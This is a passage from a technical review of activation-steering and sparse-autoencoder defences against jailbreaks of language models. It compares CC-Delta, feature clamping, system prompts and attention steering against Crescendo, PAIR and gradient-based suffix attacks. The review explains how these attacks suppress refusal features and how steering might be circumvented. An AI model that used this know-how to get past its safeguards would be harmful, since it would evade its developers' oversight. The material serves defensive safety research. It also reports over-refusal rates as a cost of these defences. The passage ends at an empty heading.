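$$R_f = \frac{|\mathrm{median}(d_f)|}{\mathrm{std}(d_f) + \epsilon},$$

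where $d_f$ is the list of differences for feature $f$ and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Features with a large typical shift and little variation come first. The output is the top $n$ features with the average shift of each. While the model writes, the defence adds a multiple of these shifts, which pushes the features back towards the values they would have without the jailbreak. The model's own safety training has to supply the refusal.

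Assogba and colleagues tested the parts of the search separately on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Averaging over whole prompts instead of matched tokens worsened the trade-off between safety and performance, as did ranking features by size of shift without the statistical tests. Without both parts, the method reached high safety only by severely reducing the model's general performance. Matching tokens did not help when the researchers applied it directly to activations, without an SAE.

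### How well CC-Delta works

The evaluation covers four models and thirteen attacks. Twelve attacks use fixed methods, and six of those rewrite the request, for example by adding an appeal to authority. The search used only five of the twelve. The thirteenth is the multi-query attack PAIR, which gets up to twenty tries per request. None of the thirteen is a multi-turn attack.

The safety score is 100 minus the average StrongREJECT score. The utility score is the average of MMLU, IFEval and a rating of the fluency of the model's answers. The table lists safety first and utility second for the twelve fixed attacks. The three steering methods are adjustable, so the table shows each at the safest setting that lowered no utility measure by more than 10 points.

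| Defence | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 / 74 | 56 / 84 | 68 / 84 | 53 / 85 |
| CC-Delta | 63 / 71 | 71 / 81 | 74 / 80 | 70 / 80 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 60 / 71 | 70 / 81 | 67 / 84 | 57 / 81 |
| Linear activation transport | 56 / 73 | 61 / 83 | n/a | 69 / 82 |
| Circuit breakers | 83 / 35 | 87 / 37 | 74 / 84 | 86 / 51 |
| Latent adversarial training | 91 / 66 | 99 / 61 | 100 / 36 | 80 / 83 |
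| Safety reminder in the prompt | 60 / 75 | 64 / 84 | 77 / 84 | 64 / 85 |

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) and linear activation transport are dense methods, which edit activations directly rather than through an SAE. CAA is the closest comparison to CC-Delta because it adds an average difference between plain and jailbroken requests at the same layer. CC-Delta was the safest of the three adjustable methods on every model, though by less than a point on Gemma 2 9B. On Llama, CAA had no useful setting within the limit. CC-Delta beat CAA on all four models on the seven attacks that were not used in the search, but CAA did better on Gemma 2 9B on the attacks that were.

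Two trained defences matched or beat CC-Delta on some models. Latent adversarial training teaches a model to behave safely while an optimizer disturbs its activations. On Qwen, it was safer than CC-Delta and reduced utility less. Circuit breakers matched CC-Delta's safety on Llama without losing any utility. Their utility scores were low on the other three models, largely because the judge rated fluency on answers to harmful requests, where circuit breakers produce gibberish by design. The scores therefore partly penalize them for working as intended. But circuit breakers also did real damage, cutting Gemma 2 9B's IFEval score from 81 to 35.

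Simpler defences also did well. A reminder in the prompt to behave responsibly beat CC-Delta on Llama with no measurable loss of utility. Applying OpenAI's moderation filter to the prompts raised safety to between 79 and 84 on all four models. This comparison favours the filter, because the utility score did not account for any safe requests that the filter would have blocked. CC-Delta can raise safety further than either defence if the operator accepts a greater loss of utility.

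Those losses fall mainly on instruction-following. IFEval fell roughly linearly as CC-Delta's safety score rose. At the strongest setting on Qwen, safety reached 99, but IFEval fell from 80 to 30 and fluency from 100 to 6. MMLU fell only from 74 to 73, so a study that checked MMLU alone would have missed nearly all of this damage. Assogba and colleagues infer that resisting jailbreaks and following instructions are closely linked. That is plausible, since a wrapper is itself a set of instructions, and a model that responds less to it may respond less to instructions in general.

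PAIR was much harder to stop. Without a defence, the four models scored between 17 and 22 for safety. Under the 10-point limit, CC-Delta raised this to between 25 and 36, and CAA to between 18 and 24. The moderation filter scored higher than both, at 36 to 43. Under a 25-point limit, CC-Delta reached 63 to 68 on three of the models but only 34 on Gemma 2 9B.

Effective steering often required changing tens to hundreds of features. Assogba and colleagues suggest that earlier work found SAE steering ineffective partly because that work changed only a handful. On Llama, all 25 of the highest-ranked features were weaker inside the jailbreak, and 19 never fired there. Jailbreaks may therefore work mostly by switching off features that a plain harmful request would activate.

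The features are hard to interpret. Automatic descriptions link the top one to legal limits on free speech, and others to musicians, healthy drinks and Java code. Some may have little to do with harm. A wrapper usually puts text before the request, so a feature that responds to the request's position in the prompt could pass the statistical tests, provided it shifted in fewer than 95% of the pairs. That would matter in long conversations, where every message after the first has text before it. Placing the same requests after harmless text of the same length would help show whether the features respond to position.

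### Contrasting harmful and safe prompts

Bhargav and Zhu (2025), in *Feature-Guided SAE Steering for Refusal-Rate Control using Contrasting Prompts*, applied the idea behind difference-in-means to SAE features. They ran Llama-3 8B on 100 pairs of harmful and safe prompts and recorded the activations of 65,536 features at layer 25. They scored each feature by the size of its average difference between the two sets (weight 1) and its consistency across pairs (weight 0.5). They then steered with a few high-scoring features at several strengths, suppressing those more active on harmful prompts and amplifying those more active on safe ones.

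Safety reportedly improved by 18.9% and utility by 11.1%. Gains in both are unusual, and there are reasons for caution. The harmful and safe prompts came from different datasets, so the scores may partly reflect differences in style. The description of the method is also inconsistent, because the stated cut-off for further testing is 1.7, but no feature can score above 1.5 with the published weights.

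Bhargav and Zhu's rule for choosing the sign also conflicts with CC-Delta's results. They suppress features that are active on harmful requests, whereas CC-Delta improved safety by restoring features that are active on plain harmful requests. Both could be right about different features. Some features might represent knowledge that the model needs to write the harmful answer, and suppressing them would make it less able to comply. Others might trigger refusal, and suppressing them would make the model more willing to comply. Both kinds would be more active on harmful prompts, so the activation difference isn't enough to distinguish them.

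### Single neurons

SAEs take time and computing power to train. In November 2026, two researchers at Anthropic tested whether a model's own neurons could be used instead. Each layer has an MLP as well as attention, and every neuron in the MLP adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's current activation. That vector can be used as a steering direction without further training.

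Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used either an AI agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons, without training or labelled examples. They based the choice on the passages that activate each neuron most, an automatic description of the neuron, and a readout of what its vectors contribute to the model's output. Steering open-weight models with the chosen neurons worked about as well as trained methods did. The neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

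Researchers had largely given up on interpreting single neurons because one neuron often responds to several unrelated subjects. Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron's effect is easier to interpret than the inputs that activate it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it promotes the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

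Nous Research's *Model Neuroscience* instead picks neurons by contrasting pairs of prompts, sometimes as few as eight. Steering with these neurons left MMLU unchanged at every strength tested, but CC-Delta's results on Qwen show that steering can do severe damage elsewhere even when the MMLU score is stable. Base models, which have had no chat or safety training, barely responded to the same steering, so the refusal mechanism probably forms during that training.

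### One direction or many

Arditi and colleagues claim that a single direction mediates refusal, and their tests on 13 models support a version of this claim. But *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found a different direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including safety refusals, refusals of tasks that the model cannot do, and refusals of requests that are too vague. The directions for safety and content policy were closer to one another than to the rest. Steering along any of the directions still gave much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. The paper also used an SAE to identify a core of features common to all the categories, plus others that shape the style of each type of refusal.

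O'Brien and colleagues also doubt that natural refusals depend on a single feature, since clamping either feature 22373 or feature 20528 can produce refusals. A single direction that controls refusal can combine many features. If a hundred features contribute to refusal, the sum of their directions is itself one direction, and adding it strengthens all hundred. CC-Delta's edit likewise amounts to adding one vector, however many features it selects.

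Ablation is the more demanding test. Suppose the hundred features have equal strength and lie at right angles to one another. If they all fire together, their combined effect lies along their sum, and ablating that direction removes all of it, but if only one fires, the same ablation leaves 99.5% of its length. Ablation worked for Arditi and colleagues, which suggests either that the features behind refusals of harmful requests fire together or that later layers respond to only one direction. But ablation left several components of refusal in place across the 11 categories in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. The evidence fits a model in which many separate concepts of harm feed into a common mechanism for refusing, with some variation by type of refusal.

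It is less clear how far that common mechanism extends. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a set of 129 two-option questions that it normally answered perfectly. When they added a statement of harmful intent, its accuracy dropped to 48.1%. Suppressing one refusal feature raised it to 93%. So a refusal feature can also make a model answer wrongly without refusing, though the researchers present this as an early result.

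Models may also encode recognising harm separately from deciding to refuse, according to earlier evidence cited in *Question, Then Affirm* (2026). The paper studied 13 cases in which a model refused a statement but stopped refusing when the prompt questioned the statement and then reaffirmed it. The activations still differed from those for the plain statement, and restoring the difference brought back the refusal in 12 cases. If Crescendo works in a similar way, the model might still represent the answer as harmful while the refusal signal stays weak, and steering along a refusal direction could make up for that. If the attack also hides the harm, steering would have to work even when the model doesn't recognise the answer as harmful.

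None of these searches used multi-turn conversations. CC-Delta could not use Crescendo conversations as it stands, because it needs the harmful request word for word and Crescendo's messages rarely state it. A similar search could instead compare the same harmful answer with and without the conversation before it, as Bullwinkel and colleagues did, and look for features that the conversation suppresses.

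## Editing activations while the model writes

A steering defence requires choosing which feature to change, how to change it, by how much, and at which layer and tokens.

### One steered step

Phi-3 Mini runs all 32 of its layers for every token it writes. O'Brien and colleagues stepped in after the sixth layer:

1. The first six layers run as usual and produce the activation $x$.
2. The SAE encodes $x$ as a list of feature values $z$, nearly all of them zero.
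3. The steering code sets the chosen feature $z_i$ to the clamp value $c$ and leaves the other features alone. Call the edited list $z'$.
4. The decoder turns $z'$ into a new activation $\hat{x}'$.
5. The code adds back the reconstruction error $x - \hat{x}$, which it calculates from the unedited list.
6. The other 26 layers run on the result, and the model picks its next token.

The cycle then starts again for the next token.

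Step 5 ensures that an unedited pass returns exactly $x$. Without it, the SAE would alter the model even if nobody edited a feature. O'Brien and colleagues measured this effect by running Phi-3 Mini on the rebuilt activations with no steering. MMLU fell from 68.8% to 66.5%, while GSM8K rose from 82.5% to 85.7%, so the SAE alone does little harm on these tests.

Adding the error back also makes it easy to work out what clamping does to the activation. The output of step 5 is

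$$x' = \hat{x}' + (x - \hat{x}) = x + W_{\text{dec}}(z' - z),$$

because the decoder's offset appears in both $\hat{x}'$ and $\hat{x}$ and cancels. The lists $z'$ and $z$ differ only in entry $i$, by $c - z_i$. Multiplying by $W_{\text{dec}}$ therefore picks out one column, the feature's decoder vector $d_i$:

$$x' = x + (c - z_i)\,d_i.$$

If $c = 12$ and the feature is at 0, clamping adds $12d_i$. If the feature is at 2, clamping adds $10d_i$. In a toy model with two numbers per activation and $d_i = (0.6, 0.8)$, a token at (4, 1) with the feature at 0 moves to (11.2, 10.6), and a token at (5, 4) with the feature at 2 moves to (11, 12). The decoder vectors in the Phi-3 Mini SAE also have length one, so clamping moves the activation by 12 units when the feature is at 0 and by 10 when it is at 2.

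If the feature is at 15, the same formula gives $-3d_i$, so clamping weakens a refusal signal that was stronger than the target. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, tested clamping only when the feature is below the target, which made no significant difference to how well steering worked.

Clamping fixes the feature's value in the SAE's list, but not how far the activation lies along $d_i$. Other features' vectors overlap with $d_i$, and the reconstruction error can too, so when the feature is clamped to 12 at two tokens, their activations can still lie at different points along that direction.

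### Adding a fixed shift

The simplest alternative is to add the same amount, $\alpha d_i$, whatever the feature's current value. With $\alpha = 12$, a feature at 0 ends at 12 and a feature at 2 ends at 14. A jailbreak that lowers the feature by 2 therefore also lowers the final value by 2, whereas clamping would cancel that loss.

On ordinary text, clamping a feature and adding its direction are often identical. With 32 of 24,576 features active at a time, the average feature is active on about one token in 770. On every other token its value is 0, so clamping it to 12 is the same as adding $12d_i$. The difference matters mainly where the feature is already active, such as in the middle of a refusal. *AxBench* used addition for its main results, which favoured simple baselines over SAEs. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes that conclusion and uses clamping.

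A fixed shift also removes the need to run the SAE during a conversation. CC-Delta, the method that restores features a jailbreak has disturbed, adds a list of shifts $\alpha s$ to the feature values. Here $s$ holds the average shift for each selected feature and zero for the rest. Putting $z' = z + \alpha s$ into the earlier formula gives

$$x' = x + W_{\text{dec}}(z + \alpha s - z) = x + \alpha W_{\text{dec}}\,s.$$

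The current feature values cancel out because the decoder is affine, meaning it multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant. Everything added to $x$ is therefore known before the conversation starts. An operator can calculate the vector $v = W_{\text{dec}}\,s$ once, store it, and add $\alpha v$ at each token, whether $s$ covers one feature or several hundred.

Assogba and colleagues ran both routes on about 15,800 token positions per model to check that they agree. The average relative difference was below 0.0000002, which is rounding error. The steering step alone took about 0.07 milliseconds per token with the stored vector and 0.9 to 2.2 milliseconds with the full SAE route, or 13 to 29 times as long.

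Clamping allows no such shortcut, because the size of its change depends on $z_i$, which the encoder has to compute. The type of SAE determines how much of the encoder must run. A TopK SAE has to score every feature, because feature $i$ is active only if its score is among the highest 32. In a JumpReLU SAE, the type that He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained for *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, each feature is active when its score exceeds its own threshold, so clamping one feature requires only that feature's score.

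### Multiplying a feature

Both clamping and shifting push towards refusal at every token, including in a conversation about gardening. Multiplying the feature's current value by a factor $\gamma$ looks like a way round this, since the change is then

$$x' = x + (\gamma - 1)\,z_i\,d_i,$$

and a feature at zero stays at zero. The table compares the edits for a feature at 0 and a feature at 2.

| Edit | Change to the activation | Feature at 0 | Feature at 2 | Encoder needed at run time |
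|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp to 12 | $(12 - z_i)\,d_i$ | $+12d_i$ | $+10d_i$ | Yes |
| Shift by 12 | $12d_i$ | $+12d_i$ | $+12d_i$ | No |
| Multiply by 6 | $5z_i d_i$ | none | $+10d_i$ | Yes |
| Clamp to 0 | $-z_i d_i$ | none | $-2d_i$ | Yes |

O'Brien and colleagues tested multiplication on feature 22373, the refusal feature from their main experiments, to see whether amplifying only an existing signal would preserve the model's other abilities. They multiplied the feature's encoder score before TopK discarded the low scores, so a feature that would normally miss the top 32 could be kept if its multiplied score was large enough.

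At a factor of 100, refusals of safe prompts rose slightly and general performance held steady. O'Brien and colleagues attribute the extra refusals to alarming words in the safe XSTest prompts, which may give the feature a weak signal to amplify. From 250 to 1,000, refusals of safe prompts rose steeply, while refusals of unsafe prompts rose only somewhat. MMLU accuracy dropped sharply once the factor passed 500, though TruthfulQA scores barely changed.

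Multiplying zero by 500 still gives zero, so the encoder must have given the refusal feature a positive score on ordinary exam questions. That score may have been tiny, since a factor of 500 turns 0.024 into 12, the clamp value that did so much damage in the main experiments. The test therefore shows that the feature is at least slightly active on harmless text, but not that the model comes close to refusing exam questions. Even slight activation defeats the purpose of multiplying, because a factor large enough to change refusals also amplifies the feature on harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that multiplication in this form cannot replace conditional steering.

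### Amplifying refusal or suppressing the jailbreak

A defence can strengthen features that produce refusals, as O'Brien and colleagues did, or weaken features that help a jailbreak succeed. The two approaches are less symmetrical than they sound because their formulas differ.

Suppressing a feature usually means clamping it to 0, which subtracts $z_i d_i$ from the activation. This changes nothing where the feature is inactive, so suppression is selective without a separate detector, provided the feature is inactive on harmless text. It also removes less than ablation, which would remove other features' contributions along $d_i$ too. By contrast, clamping a refusal feature to 12 moves the activation at nearly every token by about 12 units, even in harmless text.

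Suppression can remove only what the SAE detects. If an attack works by switching refusal features off, there may be nothing to suppress, and the defence has to turn those features back on.

CC-Delta combines the two approaches by raising the features that jailbreaks lower and lowering the ones they raise. But it uses fixed shifts for both, so it lacks the selectivity of clamping to 0. An inactive feature gets the same negative shift as an active one and ends up below zero, which would not normally happen. The decoder then moves the activation away from $d_i$. CC-Delta therefore edits activations in harmless conversations too, even when they never activate the feature it is suppressing.

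### Which layer, and which tokens

O'Brien and colleagues trained SAEs at every sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini and chose layer 6 because its training loss was far lower than the others'. They chose layer 6 of Llama 3.1 8B for the same reason. A low loss means that the features describe the activation well, but not necessarily that refusal is easiest to control at that layer. The researchers did not compare steering at different layers.

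Reconstruction can mislead even as a measure of an SAE's quality. He and colleagues trained SAEs at every layer of the small model Qwen3-1.7B and measured how much of the variation in the activations they captured and how well the model predicted text when it ran on the rebuilt activations. The SAEs captured a substantial share of the variation throughout the network, but prediction worsened much more at layers 2 to 4 than in the first two layers, then gradually recovered in the deeper ones. So an SAE can rebuild most of an activation and still lose something that later layers need. Adding the error back restores what the unedited part lost, but it can't make a poorly chosen feature cleaner.

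Because earlier work found that steering works best in the middle of a model, Assogba and colleagues tried the middle layer and its immediate neighbours. They kept the layer with the best trade-off between safety and utility on held-out data, which was layer 14 in Gemma 2 2B, 20 in Gemma 2 9B and 17 in Llama 3.1 8B. For Qwen 2.5 7B they used layer 19, the only layer with an available SAE. Testing the trade-off directly is the better rule because operators care about that trade-off, but a search over three adjacent layers could easily miss a better one further away.

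The different layers also make the two studies harder to compare. CC-Delta kept MMLU scores nearly intact on most models, while clamping feature 22373 cut them severely. But CC-Delta also chose its features differently, changed many instead of one, and worked around the middle of the model instead of near the start. Neither study measured how much each difference contributed.

Chat models surround each message with special tokens that show who is speaking. CC-Delta does not edit activations at these tokens, because its SAEs' training data contained little like them and the SAEs may encode them badly. O'Brien and colleagues wrapped all their SAE's training text in Phi-3 Mini's chat format, so its training data did include these tokens.

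In a long conversation, it also matters whether steering covers the earlier turns. When the model writes a new token, its attention uses information computed from every previous token. If steering was on from the start, that information comes from steered activations, at least in the layers after the edit. If an operator turns steering on at the eighth turn and the system reuses its stored calculations for the first seven, the new tokens are steered but the information from the earlier turns is not. Reprocessing the whole conversation with steering on would fix this but require more computation. The choice could matter against Crescendo, which depends on the accumulated text.

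### How strong to make the edit

Clamp values can't be compared directly across features, SAEs or models. Clamping feature 22992 in Llama 3.1 8B to 4 cut its MMLU score from 68% to 28%, a bigger loss than clamping feature 22373 in Phi-3 Mini to 12 caused. To make comparison easier, *AxBench* expresses clamps as multiples of the highest value recorded for the feature. If that value is 6, a setting of 2 means a clamp of 12.

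More strength does not always produce more of the behaviour. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out why in a simplified language model. They steered with a difference-in-means vector $v$, as in the search for the refusal direction. In their model, adding $\alpha v$ changes the probability of the next token $t$ from $p_0(t)$ to

$$p_\alpha(t) = \frac{p_0(t)\,e^{\alpha M(t)}}{\sum_u p_0(u)\,e^{\alpha M(u)}},$$

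where $M(t)$ measures how much likelier the token is in text that expresses the target concept than in the contrasting text. The sum runs over all possible tokens $u$ and makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a reply can open with only three words. "Sorry" has $M = 2$ and a probability of 1%, "However" has $M = 1$ and 9%, and "Sure" has $M = 0$ and 90%. At $\alpha = 2$, the probabilities are about 26%, 32% and 43%. At $\alpha = 4$, they are about 84%, 14% and 3%. "However" becomes more likely at first, as the probability of "Sure" falls, and then less likely as the probability of "Sorry" rises further. As $\alpha$ increases, a token becomes more likely as long as its $M$ is above the average $M$, weighted by probability. That average rises as probability moves to tokens with higher $M$.

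Most tokens' probabilities therefore rise, peak and fall as the steering strength grows, and tokens unrelated to the concept peak earlier than related ones. Taimeskhanov and colleagues infer a "sweet spot" where the model favours the target concept but has not yet collapsed onto a few words. The peaks also move with the context, which supports adjusting the strength to each input. Their theory is heavily simplified, assuming that each text contains only one concept and that no layers sit between the steered vector and the word scores. Still, they found the same rise and fall in tests on eleven language models.

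Experiments on whole answers had similar results. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) tested 50 behaviours, including personality traits and writing styles, and found that as steering strength increased, the target trait grew stronger up to a point and then weakened. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) steered Qwen3.6-27B towards honesty and compassion. As the coefficient rose, uniform steering pushed activations further from their target, and the text became less coherent.

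In Phi-3 Mini, refusals of both safe and unsafe prompts rose steadily as O'Brien and colleagues raised the clamp on feature 22373, but refusals in Llama 3.1 8B did not follow this pattern. Raising the clamp on Llama's feature 22992 from 6 to 8 lowered refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts from 91% to 88%, and refusals of safe WildGuard prompts reportedly fell from 57% to 0.1%. The 0.1% figure may be an error, because refusals of safe XSTest prompts rose from 30% to 50% over the same step. By then Llama was also scoring below 1% on GSM8K, so these refusal rates come from a model that had nearly stopped working.

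### One vector, four tasks

In these studies, steering too strongly weakens the intended behaviour or damages the text. Hewitt (2026) showed in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that changing the strength can also produce a different behaviour. Hewitt used gradient descent to train a single vector $v$ and four strengths, $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_4$. Adding $v$ at each strength steered a model towards a different task, such as writing with negative sentiment, and not towards the other three.

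In a second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered well for one task, but their sum steered for an unrelated third task.

These results contradict the common assumptions that a longer direction vector means more of the same concept and that adding two vectors combines their concepts. One objection is that Hewitt optimised the vectors to behave this way, whereas a refusal direction comes from averaging real activations. Hewitt replies that averages in a space with thousands of dimensions are odd objects too, and that trained vectors steer better than averaged ones. In Hewitt's view, anyone who thinks the distinction matters should define a "natural" vector precisely enough to exclude the counterexamples.

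The reply is fair about the general hypothesis, but the experiments prove only that such vectors exist, not that refusal vectors behave this way. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear. The steady rise in Phi-3 Mini's refusals suggests that feature 22373 is at least close to linear over the range O'Brien and colleagues tested.

That assurance doesn't extend beyond the tested range. An operator who has measured refusals at clamps of 10 and 12 can't safely assume that a clamp of 20 will produce more. Testing each feature alone also doesn't establish the effect of CC-Delta's combined vector, which may include hundreds of features. Similarly, tests on single messages don't establish how a fixed shift will work late in a multi-turn attack, because the conversation may already have moved the activation outside the range those tests covered.

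## What happens when a refusal feature is always on

In their main experiment, O'Brien and colleagues measured both the benefit and the harm of always-on steering. They used feature 22373, which they had found by studying a single refusal, and clamped it to 10 or 12 after the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini at every token.

### Crescendo against a steered model

The researchers chose five goals from the paper that introduced Crescendo. The goals were to get the model to write instructions for a homemade weapon, instructions for malware, an extremist manifesto, misinformation about vaccines, and an article blaming the historical gender pay gap entirely on women's choices. Phi-3 Mini refuses all five when a user asks directly.

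The researchers used GPT-4o as the attacker, with up to ten turns per conversation. They ran 90 to 110 conversations per goal and counted an attack as successful if it obtained the harmful content in any turn.

| Goal | No steering | Clamp 10 | Clamp 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homemade weapon | 88% | 76% | 45% |
| Malware | 80% | 41% | 40% |
| Extremist manifesto | 67% | 51% | 43% |
| Pay gap article | 24% | 28% | 17% |
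| Vaccine misinformation | 22% | 18% | 17% |
| Average | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% |

With the feature clamped at 12, the average success rate fell by about two fifths. In the tests described earlier, circuit breakers cut Crescendo's success rate by less than a sixth, but those tests used a different model and different goals.

About nine tenths of the improvement came from the first three goals. The changes for the pay gap and vaccine goals were small enough to be due to chance in samples of about 100 conversations. Those attacks already failed most of the time, which left less room for improvement. Another possible reason is that feature 22373 responds more to dangerous instructions than to misleading arguments.

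O'Brien and colleagues found feature 22373 in a refusal of a request nearly identical to the homemade weapon goal, so the result on that goal is not fully independent of the search for the feature. The malware result is better evidence that the effect extends to other kinds of harm. Nearly all the improvement on malware came at a clamp of 10, while most of the improvement on the weapon goal came between 10 and 12.

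These rates are for a single conversation, and an attacker can start another. If each attempt at the malware goal has a 40% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in five conversations. At the 17% rate for vaccine misinformation, the chance is about 85% over ten conversations. Always-on steering at this strength would slow down a persistent attacker but probably not stop one.

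### The cost at the same settings

O'Brien and colleagues ran the single-turn tests at the same two clamp values.

| Measure | No steering | Clamp 10 | Clamp 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Unsafe XSTest prompts refused | 90.5% | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| Safe WildGuard prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 21.6% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
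| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

At a clamp of 12, Phi-3 Mini refused more than two thirds of the safe WildGuard prompts. Some of these prompts are harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so the refusal rate in everyday use would probably be lower. The same clamp also cut MMLU accuracy from 68.8% to 36.0%, which is harder to dismiss. Guessing would score about 25%, so the model lost three quarters of its advantage over guessing. At a clamp of 10, it lost just under a quarter.

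O'Brien and colleagues suggest a clamp of 10 for balanced use and 12 where safety takes precedence. Going from 10 to 12 lowers Crescendo's average success by another 10 points and raises refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts by 5, but it also raises refusals of safe WildGuard prompts by 28 points and halves the GSM8K score. The higher setting is mainly useful against multi-turn attacks, so an operator who cares mainly about single messages would gain very little from it.

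### A system prompt and attention steering

In a 2025 revision, O'Brien and colleagues compared steering with a simpler method, a short system prompt. It instructed Phi-3 Mini to behave responsibly and to refuse further interaction if a user repeated a request in different ways or with growing insistence.

With this prompt and no steering, Crescendo succeeded in 29.4% of conversations on average, slightly less often than with a clamp of 12, and the model lost almost no accuracy. The prompt nearly describes a Crescendo attack, so it might help less against a multi-turn attack that works differently.

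With the prompt, Phi-3 Mini also refused 55.2% of safe XSTest prompts, more than it did with the feature clamped at 12. On WildGuard, it refused 18% of safe requests and about 70% of unsafe ones, both well below the rates at a clamp of 10.

The 29.4% figure is uncertain, because in a separate test with what appears to be the same system prompt, Crescendo succeeded in 71.2% of conversations on average, higher than the rate with no defence in the main experiment. O'Brien and colleagues see such discrepancies as a sign of how hard it is to use a language model as the judge. The prompt may work as well as steering against Crescendo, but these results don't show which is better.

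That separate test was part of an experiment with attention steering. Attention heads are parallel units that copy information between tokens, and Phi-3 Mini has 32 in each layer. *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (2023) introduced *PASTA*, a method that makes selected heads give more weight to a highlighted part of the prompt. The original method chooses heads by steering each one separately on small sets of examples and keeping those that rank among the best on every task.

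O'Brien and colleagues highlighted the whole system prompt. They first steered entire layers to find the most useful ones, then tested individual heads within those layers. Their two test tasks were toxic prompts and multiple-choice questions, which they combined in three ways to get three sets of 64 heads:

| Basis for choosing the heads | Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | Average Crescendo success |
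|---|---|---|
| System prompt only, no heads steered | 69.5% | 71.2% |
| Results on toxic prompts | 91.6% | 67.7% |
| Results on both tasks, one score minus the other | 90.6% | 66.2% |
| Little effect on multiple-choice questions, then results on toxic prompts | 70.8% | 72.1% |

Steering either of the first two sets of heads raised refusals of unsafe single messages by more than 20 points but lowered Crescendo's success rate by only 4 or 5 points. Judging from the percentages, each goal was probably tested in only about 30 conversations, so that small improvement could be chance. Steering the third set barely changed either result. As with clamping, steering more heads generally increased refusals and lowered accuracy.

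A defence can therefore look strong on single messages and do little against Crescendo. Clamping feature 22373 to 10 raised refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts by 32 points and lowered Crescendo's success rate by 13 points. The benefit of this clamp carried over better to Crescendo, although the two experiments had very different baselines.

### Suffix attacks and PAIR

The steering strength an operator needs also depends on the attack. One family of attacks adds a string of tokens to the end of a harmful request. The attacker searches for a string that makes a compliant answer more likely, using gradients, which measure how the model's output responds to small changes in the input. Computing gradients requires access to the model's weights.

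Clamping two features at low values cut the success rate of these attacks on Phi-3 Mini from 53.8% to 3.3%, with only a modest loss in performance. The multi-query attack PAIR was harder to stop and required a clamp of 12, which greatly reduced accuracy.

One likely reason is that an optimised suffix depends on the exact computations of the model it was made for, so even a mild change to the activations can stop it working. PAIR and Crescendo rely on the meaning of ordinary sentences, which the model still understands after a mild change. If this is right, an attacker who could compute gradients through the steered model might find new suffixes that work despite the steering. The drop to 3.3% would then partly reflect how fragile the suffixes are, making it a poor guide to how strong the steering must be to resist a multi-turn attack.

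### The same tests on Llama 3.1 8B

O'Brien and colleagues repeated the single-turn tests on Llama 3.1 8B, using two other refusal features (28305 and 22992), to see whether the trade-off was specific to Phi-3 Mini. The clamp values are much lower than those for Phi-3 Mini, but they can't be compared directly because the two SAEs have different scales.

| Feature and clamp | Unsafe WildGuard refused | Safe WildGuard refused | Safe XSTest refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
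|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 3.1% | 8.0% | 68.0% | 68.7% | 78.9% |
| 28305 at 1.5 | 72.8% | 6.9% | 5.6% | 65.6% | 69.0% | 81.4% |
| 28305 at 2 | 76.5% | 8.5% | 6.8% | 63.4% | 67.3% | 76.6% |
| 28305 at 2.5 | 80.0% | 11.9% | 8.0% | 59.1% | 64.6% | 60.7% |
| 28305 at 3 | 82.2% | 16.2% | 9.6% | 53.1% | 60.3% | 7.1% |
| 22992 at 2.5 | 76.5% | 7.9% | 5.2% | 62.0% | 52.8% | 38.9% |

This report uses the appendix's figure of 8.00% for the refusal rate on safe XSTest prompts with feature 28305 at 2.5. The paper's main results give 60.65%, which is the GSM8K score from the same row.

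At mild settings, Llama's trade-off is much better than the one in Phi-3 Mini's main results. With feature 28305 set to 1.5, it refused 13 more of every 100 unsafe WildGuard prompts and only 4 more of every 100 safe ones. It lost about two points on MMLU and none on GSM8K.

The choice of feature greatly affected Llama's math performance. Feature 28305 at 2 and feature 22992 at 2.5 produced the same refusal rate on unsafe WildGuard prompts, 76.5%, and similar MMLU scores. But Llama scored 77% on GSM8K with the first and 39% with the second. An operator who compared only refusal rates and MMLU scores could therefore choose the feature that leaves the model much worse at math.

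Raising the clamp on feature 28305 from 2.5 to 3 lowered the MMLU score by 6 points and the GSM8K score by 54. GSM8K answers require several steps of written reasoning, while an MMLU answer is a single letter. Steering acts on every token, so it can cause a mistake at many points in a GSM8K answer, and one mistake can make all the later steps wrong.

At still higher settings, Llama stopped giving usable answers. With feature 22992 set to 4, it scored 0.2% on TruthfulQA, far below chance. The Llama tests used only single prompts, so they don't show how well the milder settings would work in a multi-turn conversation.

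### Why accuracy falls

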